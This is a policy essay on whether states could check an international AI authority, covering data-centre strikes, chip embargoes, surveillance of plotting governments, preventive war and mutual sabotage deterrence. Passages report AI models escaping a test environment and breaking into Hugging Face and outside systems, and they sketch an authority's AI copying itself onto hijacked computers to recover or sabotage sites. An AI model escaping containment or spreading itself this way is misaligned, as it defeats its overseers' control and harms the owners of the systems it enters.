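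Physical attacks have already damaged data centres in wartime. In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it as well, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

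The drones did only part of the damage. Morocco World News reported that a strike started a fire at one of the Emirati sites, and that fire crews shut off both the main power and the generators. AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and that water from the firefighting caused further damage.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew longer and longer:

- In the first days, it expected full restoration to take at least a day.
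- By 3 March, it was warning of a prolonged recovery.
- At the end of April, neither the Emirati nor the Bahraini region could support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year.
- In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore the data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline, as Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported.

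By then, however, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The attack put buildings out of action for more than six months but permanently destroyed only what had no copy elsewhere. An AI authority would surely keep copies of its models at several sites. If one site were struck, the authority would lose chips and time but still have its AI.

These were ordinary cloud facilities in a war zone, so they are an imperfect guide to how a fortified AI centre would fare. In response to the attack, the UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground would protect a site from drones, but not from a government that controlled the land above it and its power lines.

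The United States would have the strongest position of any member because it hosts half of the authority's data centres, is home to Nvidia and supplies critical parts to ASML. The authority would have few physical resources left if it defied all its members, but with US support it could lose every foreign site and still have half its data centres, American chip designers and the protection of the US military.

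### Why the dependence may fade

An authority that foresaw a conflict could prepare most easily by stockpiling chips. At the failure rate Tom's Hardware calculated, spares equal to about 27% of its fleet would replace every chip that failed over three years. But to keep growing 2.5-fold a year over that period, the authority would need a reserve more than 14 times the size of its current fleet, so a stockpile could preserve its position but not replace the factories.

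The reserve would also become outdated. Epoch AI finds that developers stop using a leading chip to train frontier models a median of 3.9 years after its release. Older chips would still work, but a coalition with access to the factories would get better ones. Building the reserve would be hard while chips were scarce. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production at the end of 2025, so the authority would have to outbid other customers or get its members to give its orders priority.

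A second precaution would be to move data centres to the most loyal states. Companies already build most of them in the United States, which suggests how easily this concentration could happen without any plot. Each move would shift leverage from the smaller members to the host. Founders who wanted to keep their leverage would therefore need a rule that fixed each country's share of working chips. A rule that only counted buildings would let the authority leave old hardware abroad and put all the new hardware in one country.

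The authority could also build its own power plants. A million chips would need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, plus more for cooling. A plant on the site would protect the authority from a grid operator, but the host could still seize the site. A gas plant would also depend on a pipeline, while a nuclear reactor can run for a year and a half or longer without new fuel, and solar panels with batteries need none. Equipment is another obstacle. Rhodium Group finds that the United States is short of the machinery to generate and transmit electricity and needs help from partners such as Japan. It expects advanced nuclear power, geothermal energy and better storage to offer more options in the 2030s.

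Automated chip factories would change the balance most, because they would restore the authority's flow of new chips. According to Späth, the Chinese company Xiaomi already makes a smartphone every second with almost no human labour, and the carmaker BYD runs a plant in Xi'an that is about 97% autonomous. But these factories assemble parts made elsewhere. To be independent, the authority would have to reproduce the whole supply chain, from refined minerals to lithography machines.

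Recent attempts suggest building advanced chipmaking capacity is slow and expensive even for rich states. Japan has committed more than $16 billion to Rapidus, a new chipmaker that hopes to mass-produce advanced chips within the next fiscal year. Former ASML engineers have built a copy of an EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, but Späth could not establish whether it was fully working as of June 2026. Rhodium Group thinks China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain.

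People designed and ran all of these projects. AI that was much better at engineering might work out ASML's methods in months, though it would still have to build the machines, test them and correct its mistakes. An embargo might therefore give the authority a strong reason to automate chipmaking, and several years of superior computing power to help it do so. A coalition that relied on an embargo would be counting on being able to build working data centres faster than the authority could build chip factories.

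Copied models would weaken even the measures that take effect immediately. Running a finished model generally takes much less computing power than training it, so the authority could keep its most important systems going on a small share of its chips. Its AI might also spread to other people's computers. Rhodium Group mentions a recent case in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Copies on hijacked computers could not replace large data centres for training new models, but they might recover a lost site or sabotage the coalition's sites.

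After a first seizure, the authority could also move its most urgent work to its remaining sites within hours. AWS's customers made a similar move, but more slowly. The host governments would therefore do best to seize their sites on the same day, and they would have to agree on the plan without the authority finding out.

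## Could the authority detect and stop a coalition as it formed?

Governments planning to seize data centres in several countries on the same day have to talk to one another first, and an AI authority would be unusually well placed to notice. Its founders would have given it the job of finding secret AI programmes, and much of the information that exposes a hidden data centre would also expose governments preparing to resist.

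### The traces a coalition leaves

A counter-coalition has to take some or all of these steps:

| Step | Evidence it creates | Where the authority might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Messages, calls, unusual visits | Members' intelligence agencies, records of what officials ask the authority's models |
| Agree | Draft texts, more officials who know the plan | Informers |
| Pool money | Bank transfers, new budget lines, front companies | Financial intelligence |
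| Build compute | Chip orders, construction, electricity use, hiring | Chip registries, power records, satellite images, interviews with researchers |
| Build arms | Factory orders, military exercises | Members' satellites and spies |
| Choose a moment | Orders to police, soldiers and grid operators | Intercepted messages, inspectors and cameras at the data centres |

Records of what officials ask its AI models would give the authority a kind of information that no earlier hegemon had. A foreign ministry that used these models to translate letters or draft plans would send those papers through the authority's data centres.

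A coalition's aim determines how much it has to expose. Governments that only want to cut the power to existing data centres need no new chips or weapons, and a few ministers could settle most of the plan in person. Governments that want frontier AI of their own also have to raise money, hire researchers and build data centres.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of 20 officials has a 1% chance of informing the authority in a given year, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. With 100 officials, the chance is 63%.

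Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers who report secret AI projects and offering their families asylum. He bases this on an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If similar rewards raised each official's chance of informing within a year from 1% to 3%, a plan known to 100 officials would have a 95% chance of leaking in that time.

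### What the authority would lawfully know

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) describes such monitoring in the most detail. Its draft treaty would halt frontier AI development, whereas an AI authority would monopolise it, but enforcing either arrangement would require looking for the same violations.

A technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Former frontier researchers would give interviews, and the body could keep track of where they worked. Members would use their own intelligence agencies to look for violations and would promise not to hide relevant activity from one another's agencies. The body would pass everything it learned,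 unfiltered, to the United States and China.

If "Intelsat for AGI" had a similar rule, the United States, as the largest shareholder, would receive information about all the others. That might be more useful than its 52% of the votes, because Washington could learn which members planned to oppose it and what they wanted.

The chips themselves could supply more data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. This processor could confirm the chip's approximate location and stop it from working without a current licence. An authority that issued the licences could let them lapse if the chips were seized. But the design could require several states to approve any change in the rules, which would make it harder for the authority to use the licences against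 its members.

Searching for violations can also involve ordinary spying. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect governments to penetrate one another's intelligence agencies and investigate possible front companies. An agency that broke into a foreign ministry's network to look for hidden chips could also read the ministry's diplomatic plans.

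### What a coalition could still hide

A rival programme as large as the authority's would be almost impossible to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because other buildings of that size rarely have such large cooling systems. Smaller sites are harder to find, since one with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. But a coalition seeking parity would need gigawatts, hundreds or thousands of times the 10-megawatt threshold.

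These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a determined state concealing 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government might be able to power the site without the public grid.

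The coalition would also need unregistered chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the others are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If the authority tracked all new chips, a coalition would have to rely mainly on chips its members had hidden before the treaty took effect.

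Even a small hidden site could be useful to a coalition. Scher cites research finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Testing whether such methods work at full scale takes many more chips. A coalition could therefore hide a research team, and perhaps some AI for its own defence, but it could not reach parity with the authority in secret.

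### UNSCOM

In the 1990s, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) gave one of its members a way to spy on Iraq, the country it was inspecting. The Security Council had created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles.

UNSCOM had no intelligence section, so it asked governments for help. According to TIME, the United States lent it a spy plane and supplied satellite photographs, and at least 40 other countries contributed. In 1995 a defector from Saddam Hussein's family explained that the units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam. The inspectors decided to listen to those units' communications. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors carried commercial listening equipment in 1996 and 1997, and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the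 United States interpreted the recordings. In March 1998 American agents went to Baghdad as members of UNSCOM and installed hidden devices that sent the signals straight to the US National Security Agency.

In January 1999 the US government confirmed that it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the government gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information from the equipment had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. American officials told TIME that the devices had recorded details useful for bombing but had helped only moderately.

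UNSCOM may not have known about a second operation. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment and allegedly used them to intercept Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. The US government would not comment directly, and the UN Secretary-General and both of UNSCOM's chairmen denied knowing about the operation.

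The most dramatic and least supported allegation came from Scott Ritter, a former inspector, who claimed that an inspection team with nine CIA officials might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News noted that Ritter did not offer proof of all his claims. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone, and that American officials described the intelligence as a byproduct of the inspections.

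Even the facts that Washington confirmed are troubling. Inspectors had a legitimate reason to listen to Saddam's guards, but the government that helped them kept what it learned for its own use. A UN panel later recommended that UNSCOM hire its own inspectors where possible instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI authority could do the same, but it might still depend on American satellites and intercepts. UNSCOM is weaker evidence that surveillance can break up a coalition, because the United States was watching a single government and failed to overthrow it until the 2003 invasion.

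### The trade-off between transparency and security

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It no longer had any banned weapons, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces and question his security service to confirm that the programmes had ended. The same access would have helped the United States organise a coup. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the war.

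Coe and Vaynman argue that this dilemma has prevented many arms control agreements. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but if they see too much, their government may do better by attacking. In a simplified version of their model, without its discount on future benefits, a state will not arm secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period.
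- τ is the chance that inspectors detect the programme if it has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the state loses if the agreement ends.
- G is what it gains by succeeding, compared with what it would have after being caught.
- k is the cost of the programme.

Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 6, G is 20 and k is 1. Inspectors then need at least a 37.5% chance of detecting the programme. If they would learn enough to attack successfully once that chance exceeded 60%, both sides could accept any inspections that gave a chance of detection between 37.5% and 60%. But if λ rises to 0.3, inspectors need at least a 76% chance of detection, and no level of inspection satisfies both conditions.

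AI could make it harder to design inspections that catch a state arming without exposing its military secrets. It could help the state arm faster, so inspectors would have to see more. It could also help inspectors infer secrets from harmless-looking data, so the state could safely show them less. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a government has to consider what future AI might learn from records that inspectors collect today. Members of an AI authority might therefore agree to inspections that seemed safe when they signed the treaty and regret it a few years later.

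Careful design can ease the trade-off. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they agreed on a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could similarly confirm that a model had used less compute than a set limit without disclosing the exact amount. Daley considers such filtering essential but unproven against a hostile state. It also would not limit what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

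The other standard remedy is a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. Members who feared the authority itself would gain little from having it as the inspector, even if its AI made it seem ideal for the role. They would need an inspector that answered to someone else, or strict limits on what the authority could collect and keep.

### What AI adds to surveillance

The amount of surveillance an agency could use was once limited mainly by how much its staff could review. The British analysts who worked on UNSCOM's recordings had thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99% of it useless, according to TIME. One person working 40 hours a week would need 75 weeks to listen to 3,000 hours, of which only 30 would be useful. The American system of 1998 used supercomputers to search for key words. Language models can now transcribe and translate speech and look for a subject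 even when the speakers avoid the obvious words. Intelligence agencies do not publish how well this works on noisy intercepts or deliberate codes, but the models should let a small staff go through far more material.

AI can also help the authority collect intelligence by breaking into computer networks. In the British and American government tests of Kimi K3, the leading American models completed most of a simulated attack on a company's network. In September, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A government could protect its most important plans by keeping them on paper or on isolated computers, but it would then take longer to reach agreements with its allies.

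The evidence on satellite images is more mixed. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. AI can search far more images than people can, but it cannot detect a difference that the images do not show. The same problem also limits efforts to track missile trucks and submarines.

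Combining different sources may help the authority most. A rise in electricity use is weak evidence by itself, but stronger if three researchers have moved to the same town and a local company has bought network equipment. Daley expects AI to be good at making such connections, and a central authority would have more of the relevant information than any single government.

AI would help the coalition too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) examines whether AI favours hiding or finding, and recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. A coalition could generate thousands of messages about nonexistent plots, or set up fake companies that appeared to be buying chips. The authority would have better AI for detecting fakes, but every false lead would take some time to check, and the coalition would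 need to hide its real plans only until it acted.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose the authority monitors 190 states, of which five are plotting against it. Its detector catches 95% of plotters and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it will flag 4.75 of the five plotters and 9.25 of the 185 innocent states. Only 34% of its alarms will be right, because innocent states far outnumber plotters.

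| Detector | Plotters flagged | Innocent states flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 4.75 | 9.25 | 34% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.75 | 1.85 | 72% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 3 | 1.85 | 62% |
| Two independent checks, each 95% and 5% | 4.51 | 0.46 | 91% |

A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's, but often they won't be. A government that is secretly negotiating over a border might make unusual calls, hold unusual meetings and move money, and so fail both checks. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the authority ran the first detector every month and its errors were independent from one month to the next, it would wrongly flag 46% of the innocent states, or about 85 of them, at least once in a year.

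The coalition has a weakness that partly makes up for this, because the authority may need to identify only one plotter to find the rest through that plotter's contacts. Even a detector that catches each plotter only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of flagging at least one of the five. The authority would still have to work out which alarms were real, but it could investigate them quietly before acting.

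If the authority acted on every alarm at once, it could create the coalition it was trying to prevent. Suppose it withdrew AI services from all 14 states it had flagged. About nine of them would have done nothing wrong and would have a good reason to join the other five. States it had not flagged would learn that obeying the rules did not protect them. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain because a state that may face punishment anyway has less reason to comply.

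The authority could publish its evidence to reassure other governments, but that might reveal how it had obtained the evidence and help the next coalition avoid detection. If it kept the evidence secret, governments would have to take its word, which many would be reluctant to do because of the example of Iraq. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure them because they knew that Iraq was good at hiding things.

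### Detection without the power to act

Some opposition does not need secrecy. Members could openly criticise the authority, vote together, or publish a promise to withdraw their chips if it broke a particular rule. Spying on them would reveal little that they had not already announced. If the treaty let governments shut down data centres on their soil, they could also rehearse doing so openly and often, and a real shutdown would look like another rehearsal until it was too late to stop.

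An authority that found a real plot might also lack the votes to respond. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the Executive Council, so a plotting state with a seat could block the inspection. If the council approves it, the host country has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, which is too little time to remove a data centre but enough to destroy plans kept on paper.

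Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes requiring a two-thirds majority both for enforcement and for deciding that a non-member is no longer in good standing. The United States would need almost another 15% of the votes, so it would have to win over nearly all of the other eight founders or find support among the later investors. The United States could still act alone on what it had learned, as it did with the intercepts from Iraq, but the authority would lose the legitimacy of a collective decision.

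The authority might also lack the force to act on what it detects. It might know exactly when a government would send police into a data centre but have no troops there to stop them. Moving work elsewhere or disabling the chips would limit the damage but would not keep the site running.

### Buying off and dividing opponents

The authority might do better to break up a coalition before it acted, without using force. This would be much cheaper if the authority knew which states belonged. In the earlier example, seven states have 10 units of power each and at least five must act together to outweigh the authority's 45, so the authority has to persuade three of them to stay out. Suppose the seven would accept payments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 units of some benefit. An authority that knew who they were and what each would accept could pay the cheapest three a total of 6 units. If it knew only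 that it had to offer 3 units, and not which states were in the coalition, it would have to make the offer to all 190 states. The 183 states outside the coalition would accept, as would three of the seven, at a total cost of 558 units.

The authority could offer a hesitant government early access to a medical model, a larger share of new chips or a data centre on its territory. Under Forethought's draft treaty, only members may buy frontier chips, and outsiders may use only the models that the project chooses to offer. The project could open a new service just as a wavering government was deciding what to do. Because the service would be a normal benefit of cooperation, other governments would find it hard to prove that it was a bribe for a vote.

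The authority could also make the partners distrust one another. If it intercepted a message in which one government considered a separate deal, it could leak the message to the others, who would have good reason to react because it might be genuine. Scher suggests that police pose as organisers of secret AI projects to catch researchers willing to join. An authority could use the same trick on officials, and a few well-publicised cases would make governments suspicious of real invitations to join a coalition.

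If the authority rewards plotters, other governments may learn that they can win concessions by appearing disloyal. An authority that paid three governments this year could face similar demands from ten the next. It could avoid this by rewarding loyal governments as well, but it would then lose much of what good intelligence had saved.

Members can make such deals harder. They could require the authority to publish all its grants of chips and access, and to give every member in good standing the same terms. They could also agree in advance to tell each other about any private offer. A government would still be tempted to keep a very good offer secret, particularly if it expected the authority to discover the coalition anyway. If surveillance was improving quickly, governments still willing to resist would have to decide whether to act while they could still plan in private.

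## Would states attack before the lead became decisive?

A government that expects an AI authority to become unstoppable may decide to fight it while it still has a chance of winning. This would be a preventive war, as opposed to a pre-emptive one, in which a state strikes first because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The political scientist Karl Mueller notes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. A counter-coalition's attack on an authority that had so far kept to its charter would therefore probably be illegal.

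### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should both do better by dividing what they are disputing without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that governments hide how strong and determined they are, and so disagree about what a fair division would be. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to honour today's bargain, but it will later be able to get more by breaking its promise, and no higher body can make it comply.

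Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war result from large, rapid shifts in power. One of these causes is bargaining over things that are themselves a source of power. A country that closed its frontier AI programme to satisfy an authority would have less to bargain with the next time the authority made a demand.

The "Intelsat for AGI" project would promise countries in good standing that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those countries could punish a breach at first, but not if the project gained a decisive strategic advantage. The promise would then depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever controlled the project.

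### When fighting now is better than waiting

A simple model, close to the one in Fearon's article, shows when a declining state would attack. It makes these assumptions:

- The two sides compete for a prize worth 1 a year, such as control over how people use frontier AI.
- A war settles the matter, and the winner keeps the prize for good.
- The declining state wins with probability p1 if it fights this year and p2 if it fights next year.
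- It values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year.
- War costs it c, whenever it fights.
- If it waits, next year's bargain leaves it only what it could expect from fighting then.

A prize of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9. Fighting now is therefore worth

p1/(1 − δ) − c

If the state waits, the rising side can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize. Waiting is then worth

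1 + δ[p2/(1 − δ) − c]

The state attacks if fighting now is worth more. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition:

p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)[1 + c(1 − δ)]

The left side is large if the state is about to lose much of its strength. The right side combines the most that the rising party can offer this year with what the state saves by putting off the cost of war. With δ at 0.9, three cases give different results.

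| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Cost of war | Left side | Right side | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 0.41 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | 40 | 0.41 | 0.50 | No |
| 15% | 10% | 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | No |

Losses of 40, which a nuclear war might cause, are four times the value of the prize. In the last case the war causes small losses, but the state has already lost most of its strength and would lose little more by waiting. The danger of war is therefore greatest before the gap is wide, when a state can still win but expects it soon won't be able to.

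In the model, whether a state attacks also depends heavily on what it would lose if it were defeated without a war. In the first case, the state would attack if the war cost less than 31, because the model lets the stronger side demand more than the prize next year, up to the point where the weaker side would rather fight. If the stronger side could take only the prize, that threshold would fall to 4. A government that feared losing some influence over AI policy would accept far less destruction than one that feared for its citizens' lives.

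### The American debate over preventive war

The United States faced a choice of this kind early in the Cold War. In 1950 it had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, but American officials knew their lead would not last. That August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, suggested in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

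*NSC-68*, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. It predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. President Eisenhower raised the idea again in September 1953, when he wrote to his Secretary of State that the growing cost of deterrence might force the country to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. By early 1955, official policy had ruled out preventive war.

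The model explains part of this decision. The United States had a large lead in bombs, but this did not give it an equally large chance of winning a war with acceptable losses. American leaders could also expect to deter an attack after the Soviet Union caught up, so avoiding war did not mean accepting subjugation. Moral objections, which the model leaves out, also influenced them. The case is good evidence that leaders can pass up an opportunity to attack even when advisers urge them to take it, but weaker evidence about governments that expect to lose all means of defending themselves.

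States have been more willing to attack when the target was weak. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. An AI authority under American protection would be much more dangerous to attack.

### When nobody can see the shift

In the simple model, the declining state knows how fast it is losing ground. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, considers what happens when it does not. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. The threat of preventive war deters this investment when rivals can see it, and peace holds. When rivals cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal its new weapons only once it has them. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on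 ambiguous evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In the model, a small suspicion can be enough for a state to attack. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning now, and the same chance next year unless its rival has a secret programme that would cut it to 10%. If war costs 2 and δ is 0.9, the state attacks once it thinks the programme is more than about 19% likely. At 20%, four out of five such attacks would hit a rival with no secret programme. If war costs 10, the state attacks only above about 42%. Less costly and more effective ways to attack therefore make mistaken wars more likely, as Debs and Monteiro also found.

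An AI authority could frighten governments in this way without doing anything wrong. A research breakthrough might not change its buildings or electricity use, and the authority would inspect its members rather than be inspected by them. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became a decisive capability. Governments that accepted this would have a reason to act early.

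However, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may also hold leaders back, because they may not want to take great risks while unsure how large or close the danger is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the means of attack available. A government might order a cyberattack on a 20% suspicion but want far better evidence before launching missiles.

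### RAND's four variables

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied how likely states are to attack one another over AGI. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables of their framework from the version that RAND published.

The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. Preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, followers may think they have time to catch up. An AI authority would face a higher risk of attack on this variable, because its treaty would forbid other states from catching up.

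The second variable is how well an attack would work. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out data centres, hardening them and adding spares, so that a rival would gain little by hitting a few. This advice has a serious drawback for the founders of an AI authority, because the same measures would protect the authority from members who had good reason to stop it.

The third variable is how much an attack would harm the attacker. Members could cut the power to data centres on their own soil at fairly low risk, but a missile strike on another country's data centre could start a war. The attacker would also lose the authority's services.

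Finally, a state is more likely to attack if its leaders expect a rival to start a war later or to make excessive demands once it is stronger. An authority with a mild charter and a good record might seem safe to its members, but an excluded government that already regarded the United States as hostile would probably see it as an American weapon.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that preventive war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Their three scenarios involve competing states rather than an international body, but the result is unfavourable to a counter-coalition because the authority would have the monopoly to preserve. If some governments began building frontier AI to balance against it, the authority or its strongest member might attack them first, and could call the attack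 treaty enforcement.

A coalition would want to act before the authority's lead became decisive, but the authority would also have reason to act early, before the coalition had a working programme. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, the authority would probably also have the cheaper and more effective means. A coalition that planned to rebuild its own AI would therefore have to survive an attack during construction, when its data centres would be easy to find and not yet useful.

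### Mutual assured AI malfunction

War is an extreme response, and governments could try sabotage first. The threat of sabotage is the basis of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a theory which the Multi-Sovereign proposal adapted from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy*. Rivals might begin by covertly degrading a training run and, if that failed, physically attack data centres. A state that expected this would not bid for sole dominance.

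*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives reasons why states would behave this way. A state with sole control of superintelligence might invent new weapons faster than others could respond, and perhaps overcome nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust its assurances. They would also have the means to act, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, AI companies' security is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

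Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the theory soon after it appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises their case. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither country could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misreading could set off a conflict.

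They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If those losses are equal, it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Mueller argues in a later chapter that an attacker that is losing the race might welcome an exchange of attacks, because it would lose a less valuable programme than its rival would.

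Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They want to reduce the dangers with inspections, agreed escalation steps and talks about which activities are unacceptable. They propose one clear danger sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Other limits could stay vague. American generals, for example, have never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test the limit.

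Their answer to the objection about equal losses is less convincing. They argue that the threat would still be useful because a determined state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. That would warn others and slow the state down, but would not deter it. They also do not believe that a state would continue at all costs against such opposition, which is plausible if opponents could threaten something worth more than the forbidden research. An AI authority would have more reason to stop if it stood to lose all the data centres on its members' soil, including those running its ordinary services, than if it stood to lose a single training run.

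AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to observe one another's progress, and that doing so reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict this difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause premature attacks. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but the most dangerous period would be before those inspections worked.

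Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the previous ones hold:

1. China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States will back down to avoid a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and if each were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 39%. Even a low figure is worth taking seriously when the alternatives include a war between nuclear powers.

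Delaney thought military strikes on civilian AI sites were far outside the accepted rules of conduct. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 weaken this point a little, but Iran was already at war, and nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop the development of a future AI.

Mazarr doubts that a single moment of danger will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no state suddenly faces complete defeat. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts also regard the competition as gradual. If he is right, preventive war is unlikely, but an authority's opponents may also never see a step large enough to bring them together.

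### Members and outsiders

The argument for MAIM concerns two rival countries, each with its own AI. If the target were an international authority, its members would be attacking an organisation they belonged to.

A German government that lost faith in the project could close the sites in Germany. But to stop the project completely, it would have to attack the United States, which it depended on for protection. Few members would therefore consider open war.

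Insiders would be much better placed for sabotage. They might have citizens on the staff and know how the data centres worked, and they could damage equipment or tamper with training data. The authority would also struggle to identify the culprit among nine founding governments and any outside spies. Mueller notes that states find it hard to deter attacks that an opponent can keep secret, though such attacks tend to do less damage. Sabotage might therefore gain members some time, but if they had no agreed plan for new rules or new management, the project would recover and tighten its security.

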